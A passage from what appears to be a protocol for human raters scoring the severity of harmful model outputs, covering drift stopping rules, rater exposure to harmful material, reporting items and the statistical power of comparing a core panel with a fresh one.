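All rating stops if the average severity score on days 6 and 7 differs by more than 0.2 points from the average on days 2 and 3. The team then retrains all raters and analyzes the scores from before and after the stop separately. Because outputs are rated in random order, those from the two periods should be about equally severe. With 1,200 scores in each period and a standard deviation of 1.2 points, chance would rarely produce a gap larger than 0.1 points.

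The main ratings take 160 hours of reading, and the baseline, known items, repeats and fresh panel add about 40. These checks also expose raters to more harmful material. If 10% of the outputs are harmful, a core rater reads 60 harmful outputs in the main set, about 4 more among the repeats and 20 among the known items, so the checks increase exposure by 40%. A team worried about distress could halve the number of known items, but it would then take longer to notice a struggling rater.

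**What to report.**

- The average severity and the share of violations for each version, before and after any correction, with confidence intervals.
- The trend in severity, alarm and surprise across days 2 to 9, for each type of harm and each rater.
- The change on hidden repeats, separately from the trend on new outputs.
- Hits and false alarms on known items, with d′ and c.
- The difference between core and fresh raters on the random 200, after subtracting their difference on the baseline. The high-stakes cases belong in a separate table, because the team picked them partly for their extreme scores.
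- Every pause, withdrawal, retraining session and departure from the plan.

The comparison between groups is rough because the fresh panel has only four people. If raters' usual harshness varies by 0.5 points, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 0.3. Subtracting the baseline could reduce this to about 0.17, assuming that each person's single scores vary by about a point. A gap of 0.2 points would then be too small to interpret, but half a point would be good reason to doubt that the core raters' later scores reflect how newcomers react.
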